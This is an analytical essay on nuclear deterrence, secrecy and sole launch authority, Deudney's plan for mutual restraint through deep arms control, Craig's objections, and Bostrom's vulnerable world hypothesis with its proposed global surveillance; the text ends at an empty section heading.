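If deterrence kept the peace between the superpowers, it might do the same for other rivals. Waltz concluded in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or rapid spread. He thought that rulers of poor or unstable countries also want a country left to rule, and that Westerners who assumed otherwise were prejudiced. He argued that a small nuclear force could give Pakistan a cheaper alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India.

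The pace of nuclear spread mattered because new nuclear states needed time to protect their forces and learn the limits of what they could do with them. An enemy might also be tempted to strike a new programme before it produced a weapon. Waltz thought such strikes would achieve little, and argued that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 had only made Arab governments more determined and more secretive. He wanted the United States to judge each country separately and sometimes let a programme go ahead, but not to hand out bombs.

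Waltz argued in a later essay for The National Interest, *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, that only nuclear weapons could dissuade the United States from imposing its will on other countries. President George W. Bush had named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" in 2002, and invaded Iraq the next year. The record since then broadly fits Waltz's argument. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and nobody has invaded it, whereas Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before Iran had a weapon. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, the South Korean capital, before 2006, so the bomb may not be the only reason nobody has invaded.

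Waltz counted seven nuclear states 35 years into the nuclear age and thought there might one day be ten, twelve or eighteen. There are now nine. The spread has been as slow as he wanted, but probably in part because the great powers kept up the opposition he considered excessive.

### Secrecy and sole authority at home

A state that uses nuclear weapons to protect its independence has to decide who may fire them. In the United States the president can order their use without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or anyone else. Officers check that the order is genuine, and they might refuse one they believed illegal. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, so after the warning and a briefing the president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before it landed. In France a decree of January 1964 gave the president the power to order a nuclear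 strike.

The secrecy began earlier, in January 1947, when the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a small group of ministers decided to build a bomb without consulting the full cabinet. Parliament learned of the decision more than a year later, from a brief answer to a question, so voters could not debate a choice on which their lives might depend.

Citizens left nuclear strategy to a small group of officials and experts because it seemed too technical for anyone else. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, called this kind of rule guardianship in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He took the idea from Plato, who thought that a specially qualified few should govern. Dahl objected that decisions about nuclear strategy were also moral ones, which experts had no special ability to make.

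Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, considers nuclear weapons incompatible with democracy. She argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a president can launch missiles without Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, and without the large numbers of people willing to fight that a conventional war requires. Waring, in *The Future and the Bomb*, quotes her view that the weapons have "infantilized and miniaturized our political institutions". He sees the bomb as a triumph of the mid-century state, which put 130,000 people to work on it at 30 sites. He thinks today's arsenals help preserve a form of government whose authority is fading. As evidence, he cites governments' poor performance during the coronavirus pandemic, but many of those governments were still able to close their borders and order people to stay at home.

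Waltz knew of the fear that nuclear states would become more secretive and authoritarian. He gave four replies, but they concern arms races and the danger of unstable governments losing control of the weapons. He did not explain in any of them why a stable government with nuclear weapons would remain accountable to its citizens.

Waltz's theory suggests that some of the concentration of power is unnecessary. He wanted forces that could survive an attack without firing early on what might be a false alarm, and a government with such a force would have time to consult before it retaliated. The case for letting one person decide is even weaker for a first strike, since the president would choose when to launch it. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Edward Markey, have proposed since 2016 that a first strike should require a declaration of war, but Congress has not passed their bill.

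The decision to retaliate is harder to share with a legislature. Brodie pointed out in 1946 that the president, the president's successors and the top military commanders were all in Washington. He doubted an attacker could count on killing everyone who might take charge, but thought one bomb there might still throw the country's resistance into complete confusion. Someone outside the capital therefore needs to be able to retaliate, and that person is more likely to be a military officer than a legislator. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

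Nuclear weapons have therefore helped some states resist foreign control while making a vital part of their policy less accountable at home. They are not the only cause of this loss of accountability, since large standing armies and intelligence services also strengthened presidents and prime ministers during the Cold War. In each case, authority moved from parliaments and voters to a few people inside the government, not to a body above the state.

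### Accidents and the Cuban crisis

Waltz's case depends on cautious governments, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, stresses that air bases, warning centres and submarine crews handle the weapons directly. Military organisations have their own habits and interests, and even a safety device can cause an accident. In their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz and Sagan debated whether more nuclear states would be better or worse.

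Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes an incident during the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was trying to make the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles from the island. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for pilots to take off, and they ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

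The two leaders' conduct during the Cuban missile crisis fits Waltz's theory well. Jervis describes the outcome as a compromise, because President John F. Kennedy was willing to make concessions to avoid using force. But some of Kennedy's advisers, who did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, urged him to bomb or invade the island. On 27 October, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close its captain came to firing.

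The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars who credit good crisis management for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis become overconfident about managing the next crisis. He has a point. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were both very cautious, but they still depended partly on luck because neither could restrain people whose situation he knew nothing about.

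Deterrence theorists can reply that an accident leads to war only if several frightened people act on it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few and reported a false alarm. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, also rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. In 1981 he had predicted that a few carefully aimed warheads would sober everyone involved and lead them to stop quickly.

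This last claim is much less certain than the claim that leaders fear nuclear war. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, in Texas National Security Review, discusses Schelling's advice during the Berlin crisis. He argued that if the West was losing there, the president should launch a limited nuclear strike on Soviet territory to show resolve. Soviet commanders might have mistaken the strike for the start of an all-out attack, and neither government had any experience of stopping a nuclear war.

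### What decades without nuclear war can show

Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no state used one in war in the 77 years to 2026. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one throughout that period. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 93 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one about twice as likely. But even the lower rate would mean about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war over the next century.

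The record of 77 years without a nuclear war counts against the most alarming estimates. If the risk had been 4 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only about 4 per cent. But the record does not show whether the arrangement is fairly safe or would probably fail within a few generations. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

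Nuclear weapons may also not be the reason for the peace. The political scientist John Mueller considered them essentially irrelevant, because the Second World War had already shown the great powers how terrible a modern war would be. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth, and few people would want to try either. Jervis replied that most people in Germany and Japan survived the war and many later prospered, and that the Allies won. Governments could also hope for a quick victory with conventional weapons, as Germany did in 1940. Jervis has the stronger argument, though some of the caution he credits to the bomb may come from memories of 1945.

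Besides counting years, deterrence theorists point to how nuclear rivals behave. Jervis noted in 1988 that the superpowers had gone more than a quarter of a century without a severe crisis. This supports their case, but Petrov's false alarm happened in that period, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. India and Pakistan have fought since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, in Kargil in 1999 and with missiles and aircraft in May 2025. Both times the fighting remained limited, as Waltz would have expected, but the weapons did not prevent it.

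Competition between nuclear states has also been fiercer than the theory predicts. Waltz considered arms races pointless once each side could retaliate, but the superpowers went on building weapons designed to destroy each other's forces. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey, 2023) reviews four recent books that explain why states with nuclear weapons still pursue ambitious military and foreign policies. Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* accepts that a secure second-strike force can deter an attack but doubts that its political effects were as extensive as Jervis expected. These critics weaken Waltz's prediction of a calm nuclear world, but the states they describe remain firmly in charge of their own security.

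Waltz's final defence was that a non-nuclear world had effectively ceased to be an option when the United States built the bomb. Governments could only choose how to live with it, and a dangerous system could still be the best one available. Jervis accepted that only a world government could eliminate the possibility of war. Anyone who rejects world government as unattainable or tyrannical therefore has to accept some risk of war, but states could make that risk lower than it is under deterrence alone by agreeing to have fewer weapons and to keep them further from immediate use.

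## The argument for mutual restraint without a world state

Deudney thinks that once weapons can destroy whole countries from far away, it is too dangerous either to leave states without any common authority or to put them under a world state. He wants states to restrain one another as the parts of a federal republic do, with no ruler above them. Governments that agree to keep fewer nuclear weapons, and to keep them less ready for use, can still drop the agreement and prepare for war on their own. Deudney wants such agreements to go much further, until no leader could start a nuclear war alone or at short notice.

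### Danger from neighbours and from rulers

Theorists of international relations usually contrast anarchy with hierarchy, where one party commands the others. Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) adds a third arrangement, "negarchy", where the parties restrain one another and none rules. The book shared the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award, according to the Global Governance Forum's page on Daniel Deudney.

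Deudney begins with the dangers people need protection from. Realists such as Waltz write mainly about attack by other states. Older republican thinkers, including the framers of the American constitution, were just as afraid of the government at home, which can imprison or kill its subjects. Both dangers are minor when the state that poses them is weak or far away, but they become intolerable when it has plenty of destructive power and can use it quickly.

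His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, which he calls the "Philadelphian system" after the city where delegates wrote the constitution. The states gave up the right to make treaties and could not keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, but they kept their militias. The federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. The union was not a state by Weber's test because it had no monopoly of legitimate force, but its members were too closely bound to count as independent countries.

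The American union kept its members from going to war with one another for more than seventy years. Then eleven states left it to protect slavery, and the war that followed killed at least 600,000 people. If a union of nuclear powers failed in the same way, there might be nobody left to repair it. Deudney would include a right of withdrawal in the nuclear union's constitution so that leaving would not be a reason for war, but a government could then leave to rearm.

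### Muskets, railways and missiles

Deudney thinks a security arrangement has to cover the whole area from which an enemy could suddenly do overwhelming harm. That area grows as weapons reach further and arrive faster. In Craig's summary of *Bounding Power*, states grew to keep up with destructive technology until the Second World War, which overwhelmed European-sized states and left two continental superpowers.

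An army with muskets, marching 20 kilometres a day, needed fifty days to cover 1,000 kilometres, and its guns were accurate to roughly 100 metres. A medium-sized kingdom with fortresses on its frontier had weeks to respond to an invasion, and distant states could hardly threaten it. Wars were frequent, but a government could survive them without sharing a common authority with every other government.

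A troop train moving at 40 kilometres an hour covered the same distance in about a day. Railways also let governments supply millions of soldiers far from home, so a country with a continent's people and factories could use much more of its strength in war. The British historian John Seeley predicted in 1883 that if the United States and Russia held together, they would dwarf France and Germany within about half a century.

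A ballistic missile covers 1,000 kilometres in about ten minutes and can reach almost anywhere on Earth in less than an hour. Deudney says missiles are ten thousand times as fast as railways, which seems much too high. A fast train travelled at about 100 kilometres an hour and a long-range missile travels at about 25,000, or about 250 times as fast. That is still enough for his argument, because even a country the size of Russia no longer has time to absorb an attack and mobilise. If a continent is too small to provide safety, the arrangement has to include every state that has such missiles.

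Climate research gave Deudney another reason to think in terms of the whole planet. In the 1980s scientists calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill the interiors of the continents for several years and ruin harvests. A country that launched a large nuclear attack might therefore starve its own people and those of neutral countries, even if its victim never fired back. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this.

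The historical record fits the theory only loosely. Small states such as Switzerland and the Netherlands survived the age of railways, while the Soviet Union, the largest state in the world, broke up with its nuclear arsenal intact. Deudney can answer that small states survived partly by joining alliances, which are also security arrangements on a larger scale. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, since almost any surviving state has some arrangement with its neighbours. Deterrence theorists can also accept everything he says about missiles and still see no need for a larger union. His conclusion about scale therefore depends on how likely deterrence is to fail.

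### Repair, reform and revolution

Deudney divides nuclear thinkers into three schools, according to how much political change they believe the bomb requires.

The repair school thinks the bomb requires very little change. Its members see the bomb as the latest in a long series of new weapons, and expect governments to deal with it through better strategy and better weapons. They want large and varied arsenals that give a president many military options. They also distrust treaties. One of them, the strategist Colin Gray, wrote that arms control was "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Deudney thinks this school has had the most influence on what nuclear states do.

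Brodie, Waltz and Jervis belong to the reform school, which relies on deterrence and keeps states in charge. Reformers disagree about how much help deterrence needs. Waltz thought a modest force that could survive an attack was nearly enough, but people like Sagan, who worry about accidents and false alarms, have more reason to want treaties that make the weapons safer. Schelling is harder to place, because Deudney cites his work on arms control under reform, but his advice to launch a limited nuclear strike in a conflict over Berlin is closer to repair.

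The revolution school believes that states can no longer provide security on their own and must give up some of their authority over force. Herz belonged to it in 1957, though his retraction moved him towards reform. Morgenthau, Wendt, Craig and Deudney also belong to it, but Deudney disagrees with the other three about the world state. An early and very different member was the American writer James Burnham, who proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then set up a world government.

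Craig draws the line elsewhere. He calls any plan that leaves the system of states intact reformist, including the pursuit of American nuclear superiority, which Deudney would call repair. But both men put themselves and each other on the radical side. They disagree about what should replace the present system, though neither thinks deterrence can be made safe enough to keep.

In Deudney's account, the revolution school was most influential between 1945 and about 1960, before the superpowers had built most of their weapons and before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. Many people then expected a nuclear war within a few years unless governments changed the world order. As the arsenals grew and the war did not come, interest in radical change faded. Pressure for shared control was therefore strongest when states could do each other much less harm than they could twenty years later. This is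 evidence against any simple link between how much harm states can do each other and the pressure for shared control.

### What deep arms control would involve

Some advocates of abolition, such as Jonathan Schell, saw arms control as a poor substitute for getting rid of the weapons. Deudney treats the two as parts of a single project that runs from "shallow" to "deep". A shallow treaty may cap the number of missiles but leave the permitted ones ready to fire. Deep arms control would continue until no state had a nuclear weapon deployed. At every stage, the aim is to increase the time between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the ability to carry it out.

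The steps require very different amounts of authority above the state.

| Step | What would change | Level of shared authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer delivery vehicles | Governments scrap missiles and bombers, and eventually all ballistic missiles | Level 2 if satellites do the counting, level 3 if inspectors also visit factories and bases |
| Slower launch | Crews take missiles off alert or remove parts, so that firing them takes hours or days | Level 2 as a promise, but usually level 3 if rivals want proof |
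| Separated warheads | Guards keep the warheads in stores far from the missiles | Level 3, because a satellite cannot see whether a missile carries a warhead |
| Standing inspection | Monitors check weapons stores and a full inventory of plutonium and enriched uranium | Level 3 |
| Shared decisions and courts | Leaders need a second authority's approval to use the weapons, and can face trial for breaking the rules | Level 4 if a foreign or common body can bind them, otherwise no transfer |

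Deudney gives priority to ballistic missiles because they leave so little time. A bomber takes hours to reach a distant target and commanders can recall it on the way, but they cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch. Past agreements between Washington and Moscow also dealt mainly with missiles and aircraft rather than warheads. Governments can adopt some limits without a treaty. Analysts believe that China and India long stored most of their warheads apart from their missiles, without giving any outside body authority over the weapons.

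At the deepest stage, each nuclear state would dismantle its deployed weapons but keep the means to rebuild them in isolated, heavily protected sites. Schell had proposed something similar. In Deudney's version, the sites would be alike in all the member states, defended against aircraft and missiles, and open to monitoring by the other members. A false report of five incoming missiles, like the one Petrov received in 1983, could not trigger a nuclear launch within minutes, because no weapons would be ready to launch. When no missiles arrived, everyone would soon know that the alarm was false.

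Schelling warned in 2009 that governments able to rebuild their weapons would also have plans to do it in a hurry, and that a crisis might turn into a race to finish first. Deudney's protected sites are meant to make winning the race less useful. If one country had its first bombs on the seventh day and its rival on the tenth, the first country would have three days to destroy well-defended sites with a handful of weapons. But it could still threaten the rival's cities, and the rival would have to decide whether to give way or hold out until its own weapons were ready.

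Other parts of the plan are meant to keep new weapons from undoing old agreements. Governments would stop producing plutonium, reduce uranium enrichment and publish the results of their weapons tests or, better still, test them together. Deudney also revives the physicist Niels Bohr's 1950 proposal for open scientific laboratories, and points to the Antarctic Treaty, under which countries share research and may inspect one another's bases. He would have leaders regularly swear an oath to the union's constitution. He also suggests that those with authority over nuclear weapons might occasionally watch a real explosion from the closest safe distance, so that they remember what the weapons do.

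Nothing in the design reaches level 5. Deudney considers a global military body with a monopoly on the remaining nuclear capacity, but expects nuclear states to resist it. The union he prefers would ideally have almost no armed force of its own. Member states would change their own constitutions in parallel so that no single leader could order a nuclear attack, and common courts could hold individual leaders criminally responsible. The courts are the clearest transfer of authority in the plan, and probably the part that nuclear states would find hardest to accept.

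### Who would run it, and who would enforce it

Craig argues in a 2019 article that an order of this kind would in practice be American rule. He thinks only the United States had the resources to organise it, and that Deudney had already tied the idea to American power. In 2012 Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry proposed a US strategy aimed at the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig replies that Russia and China will not disarm under a system they believe Washington controls, just as Stalin would not in 1946. If they stay out, the members will have to keep their own weapons ready against them, and the world will remain much as it is now.

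Craig considers two ways of bringing Russia and China in. The West could wait for them to become liberal democracies, but that might never happen, and waiting makes little sense if the danger is urgent. Or the United States could gain enough nuclear superiority to force them to join. That would risk the war Deudney wants to prevent, and success would leave one country ruling the rest.

His other objection is that nobody in Deudney's union could make a nuclear state obey. Suppose a government refuses to let inspectors look for bombs they suspect it has hidden. If the union cannot force its way in, other governments will hesitate to disarm. If it can, it has the kind of army Deudney wanted to avoid. The courts would face the same problem. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest in March 2023, but nobody can enforce it in Russia, where he has remained in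 power.

In a later essay, Craig predicts that fear of hidden bombs would stall disarmament once only two or three nuclear states were left. He imagines an American president facing a Russian autocrat with designs on Europe, and asks whether even committed advocates of disarmament would want the president to give up the last American bomb. He thinks recessed arsenals take account of cheating but are only a halfway measure.

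Deudney's best reply on enforcement is that other states' ability to rebuild their weapons would serve much of the purpose of an enforcer. In the case Craig describes, the president would not have to disarm irreversibly. If Russia revealed ten hidden bombs and the United States needed a month to rebuild, Russia would have a temporary advantage but would know that retaliation was coming. A month is still long enough to blackmail a country that cannot hit back. The value of a temporary monopoly is uncertain. Craig says that the Soviet Union repeatedly backed down while only the United States had the bomb, but the Soviets also blockaded West Berlin for almost a year during that period. This kind of enforcement would also leave countries that cannot build a bomb unprotected, unless someone else agrees to protect them. And Craig is right that some risk of nuclear war would remain, because the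 arrangement still relies on deterrence, with retaliation delayed until states rebuild.

The charge of American dominance damages Craig's own proposal more than Deudney's. A government that rejects foreign inspectors because they might serve Washington is even less likely to hand all its nuclear weapons to a world state. Craig would rely on a compromise among the great powers, but a compromise that could create a world state could surely also produce a missile treaty. Deudney similarly thought in 2019 that states were far more likely to accept verified reductions in their weapons than to set up a central body with decisive military power (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*).

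At least one illiberal superpower has also taken up these ideas. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and a much stronger United Nations. According to Deudney, Gorbachev's advisers justified this in Marxist terms by treating all of humanity as the class whose interests the Communist Party should advance. Soviet physicists had discussed arms control with Western scientists for years at the Pugwash conferences. So the programme did not have to come from Washington or use liberal language. But Gorbachev was also opening up Soviet politics and trying to rescue a failing economy, so his example is weak evidence of what a confident autocracy would accept.

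Craig's objection applies to some parts of the design much more than others. Two hostile governments can count each other's missiles, or send their own inspectors to check that warheads are in storage, without a third party running the system. An autocrat might agree to this without giving up anything at home. But open laboratories, courts with power over national leaders and a second authority over nuclear launch would limit how an autocrat governs. Democracies might refuse these measures too. The United States, for example, has never joined the International Criminal Court. Deudney's case is therefore much stronger for levels 2 and 3 than for level 4, where his union would begin to take authority from its members.

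### Why governments have not acted

Lewis-Jones thinks the debate between Craig and Deudney leaves out the important question of why governments have not already agreed to one plan or the other if nuclear war threatens every state's survival. Lewis-Jones argues that the danger is not remote, citing a recent war game about a conflict over Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange. The game shows that experienced people can reach such an outcome, but it can't be used to estimate how often a real war would end that way, because players in a war game have no cities to lose.

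Lewis-Jones draws an answer from research on "ontological security", a state's need for a stable idea of what it is. A long rivalry can meet this need even though it is dangerous, because each side knows its role and its enemy. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist, so disarming would mean giving up part of its identity as well as its weapons. Lewis-Jones argues that survival cannot be the real motive for deterrence, since deterrence puts survival at risk.

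This last step doesn't follow. People accept risky surgery when they think the disease is worse, and a government may accept a small risk of nuclear war because it sees a larger risk of conquest without the bomb. Pride and fear are also hard to tell apart as motives, because either can lead a government to refuse to disarm. South Africa offers some evidence for fear. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as Soviet and Cuban involvement in southern Africa was ending, though its white rulers also expected to lose power soon and may not have wanted to leave the weapons to their successors.

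Lewis-Jones proposes "common security", an idea that a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme made popular in 1982. Rivals would seek safety with each other instead of against each other, and the great powers would keep their rank and sovereignty while they disarmed. This addresses Craig's complaint about American dominance more directly than Deudney does, since it doesn't require Russia or China to become liberal. But Lewis-Jones says much less than Deudney about inspection or what happens when someone cheats. Changing attitudes would need little more than consultation, but disarmament would still require the inspections that Deudney describes. And a government such as North Korea's, which saw Libya give up its nuclear programme in 2003 and NATO bomb Libya in 2011, would want protection from attack before it worried about its identity.

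## The argument that widely available weapons require surveillance

Deterrence and mutual restraint both suit a world in which only governments can build the most destructive weapons. A government has a capital, a population and usually a wish to survive, so other governments can threaten it or bargain with it. Beginning in the mid-1980s, according to Deudney, the fear that nuclear weapons might leak to radical groups became an important argument for abolishing them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if individuals could make such weapons themselves.

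### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

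Bostrom's main illustration is an altered nuclear history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. A government that learned this first might close its physics departments, but the expelled students would try to work out why, and scientists abroad would discover the secret for themselves. It might then confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Even in his optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the police raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials.

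Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world order changes enough to prevent it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or something equally bad, such as a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

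Nick Bostrom argues that three features of the present world order make it unsafe. The police cannot watch people closely enough to make a widely condemned act virtually impossible. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

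No record of safety could refute a claim about what technology will do "at some point". The idea is more useful for assessing particular technologies by how much harm one attempt could do and how many people could make an attempt. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

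### Different dangers, different remedies

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people with extreme motives, once the means are common | Very effective policing inside every state |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive | Powerful states with a strong incentive to attack | Global governance |
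| 2b | Global warming several times worse than expected | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Responsible people who misjudge a hidden risk | More caution, provided that others do not rush ahead |

His remedies for types 1 and 2a have very different effects on the state. Easy nukes would require governments to monitor their own citizens and intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. This would give the state new powers and a new reason to exist. People would need its protection more than ever, mainly against one another, whereas Herz thought nuclear weapons had ended the state's role as people's protector.

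Policing of this kind does not stop one government from attacking another. Bostrom warns that it could make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. For type 2a, he wants an institution that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, and that might keep its own arsenal. This is close to Craig's world state, at the top two levels of shared authority. But Bostrom adds that, for this purpose alone, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would also be enough. Other states would then lose authority to a rival rather than to a common body above them all.

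### How many attempts the police must stop

Suppose a million people have the means to cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. If the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that somebody will act approaches certainty as their number grows.

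If those odds apply to a single year, stopping 99 per cent of attempts is not enough, because a 1 per cent yearly risk makes a disaster more likely than not within a century. To keep the risk over the century near 1 per cent, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts.

The calculation assumes that each person's success or failure is independent of everyone else's, which is probably not quite true. Suppose there is an even chance that the method works for nobody, and that otherwise each person has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster is now about 43 per cent. When disasters happen, there are more likely to be several. Policing can fail in the same way, because a trick that gets one plotter past the police may work for all of them.

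*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The argument's calculation requires only a few such people if the means are widely available, but the objection is stronger if those people rarely have the skill to cause one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it killed no one when it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993. Two years later, it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's subway.

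### When one state refuses

If every government policed its territory well enough, preventing a type 1 danger would require no authority above the state. But suppose a tenth of the million capable people live in a country that does not police them. Even if all other governments stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the one country. The risk would rise if would-be attackers moved there. Bostrom points out that biologists with bad intentions can already look for countries with laxer rules.

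A government that refuses to carry out this surveillance might have good reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom says it would still resemble a failed state that shelters pirates or terrorists, because its refusal would put everyone else's lives at risk. He thinks a global institution should be able to compel it to comply.

Other governments could also do this themselves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, and the United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan and overthrew the Taliban. In April 2004 the UN Security Council took a less violent approach with Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The resolution was binding, at level 4, but it relied on national governments for enforcement and gave them more policing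 to do.

The case for a permanent authority above states is strongest when the harm would cross borders and other governments can't persuade or coerce a state that refuses to cooperate, or protect themselves from it. But if that state is a great power with nuclear weapons, a common authority would struggle to coerce it too. Bostrom's argument shows why such an authority might be useful, but it has the same enforcement problem as Craig's and Wendt's.

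### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones would send encrypted video and sound to AI programs that look for suspicious activity. If the programs found any, an officer at a monitoring station would watch the video and could question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People could take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own.

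Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about US$140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He doesn't itemise the $140, which is a price he thinks the technology might fall to. He expects some savings on ordinary police work, courts and prisons.

False alarms would be a serious problem because real plotters are so rare. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are about 8,000 in the world. A system that catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every plotter. If an officer glances at the video and moves on, a false alarm mainly wastes staff time and invades someone's privacy. But Bostrom also discusses locking people up in advance when unreliable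 signs suggest a more than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

The surveillance system would also be very useful to a dictator. Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve its use, and that software should hide faces and names unless an investigation needs them. These safeguards would help against a corrupt officer, but much less against a government that can replace those bodies or change the software.

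Bostrom also thinks a country can't safely wait until it needs the system, because a dangerous discovery might spread within hours or days, while a reliable surveillance network would take years to build. He therefore considers building one early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, but replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Governments do act hastily after an attack. For example, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after 11 September 2001. But a government that already had the careful system might remove its limits in the next panic.

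Bostrom leaves the balance of these arguments open. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him, and one reader complained that it treated him as an advocate of positions he was only analysing. The complaint is fair, though Bostrom does say that the hypothesis gives some reason to favour both stronger surveillance and stronger global governance.

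### Caplan on tyranny that lasts

The American economist Bryan Caplan wrote *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage he reproduced on the website Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that a world totalitarian government has a 5 per cent chance of emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. He also argued that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely.

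In an extract on Econlib (2005), he argued from how totalitarian regimes have ended that they last only if each generation of leaders passes power to successors who still believe in the system. Contact with freer countries can demoralise those successors, but a regime that cuts itself off falls dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. This makes Kant's worry about a world state with no outside refuge more specific, because foreign countries also weaken a tyranny when its elite see that people live better there.

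North Korea is a partial exception. The same family has ruled it since 1948, despite a much richer and freer South Korea next door, so outside examples are clearly not always enough. But isolation has also impoverished the country, as Caplan would expect.

Caplan's argument is strongest against the combination of Bostrom's two remedies. If each state watches its own people, some states will probably watch less than others, and people elsewhere will be able to see the freedom they lack. A global authority set up to enforce surveillance would have to eliminate those differences, and would treat the freest country as the most dangerous. The 5 per cent figure deserves little weight, since nobody has a good method for estimating events over a thousand years, but the conflict between closing every safe haven for attackers and preserving any refuge from tyranny doesn't depend on it.

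### Making attacks fail

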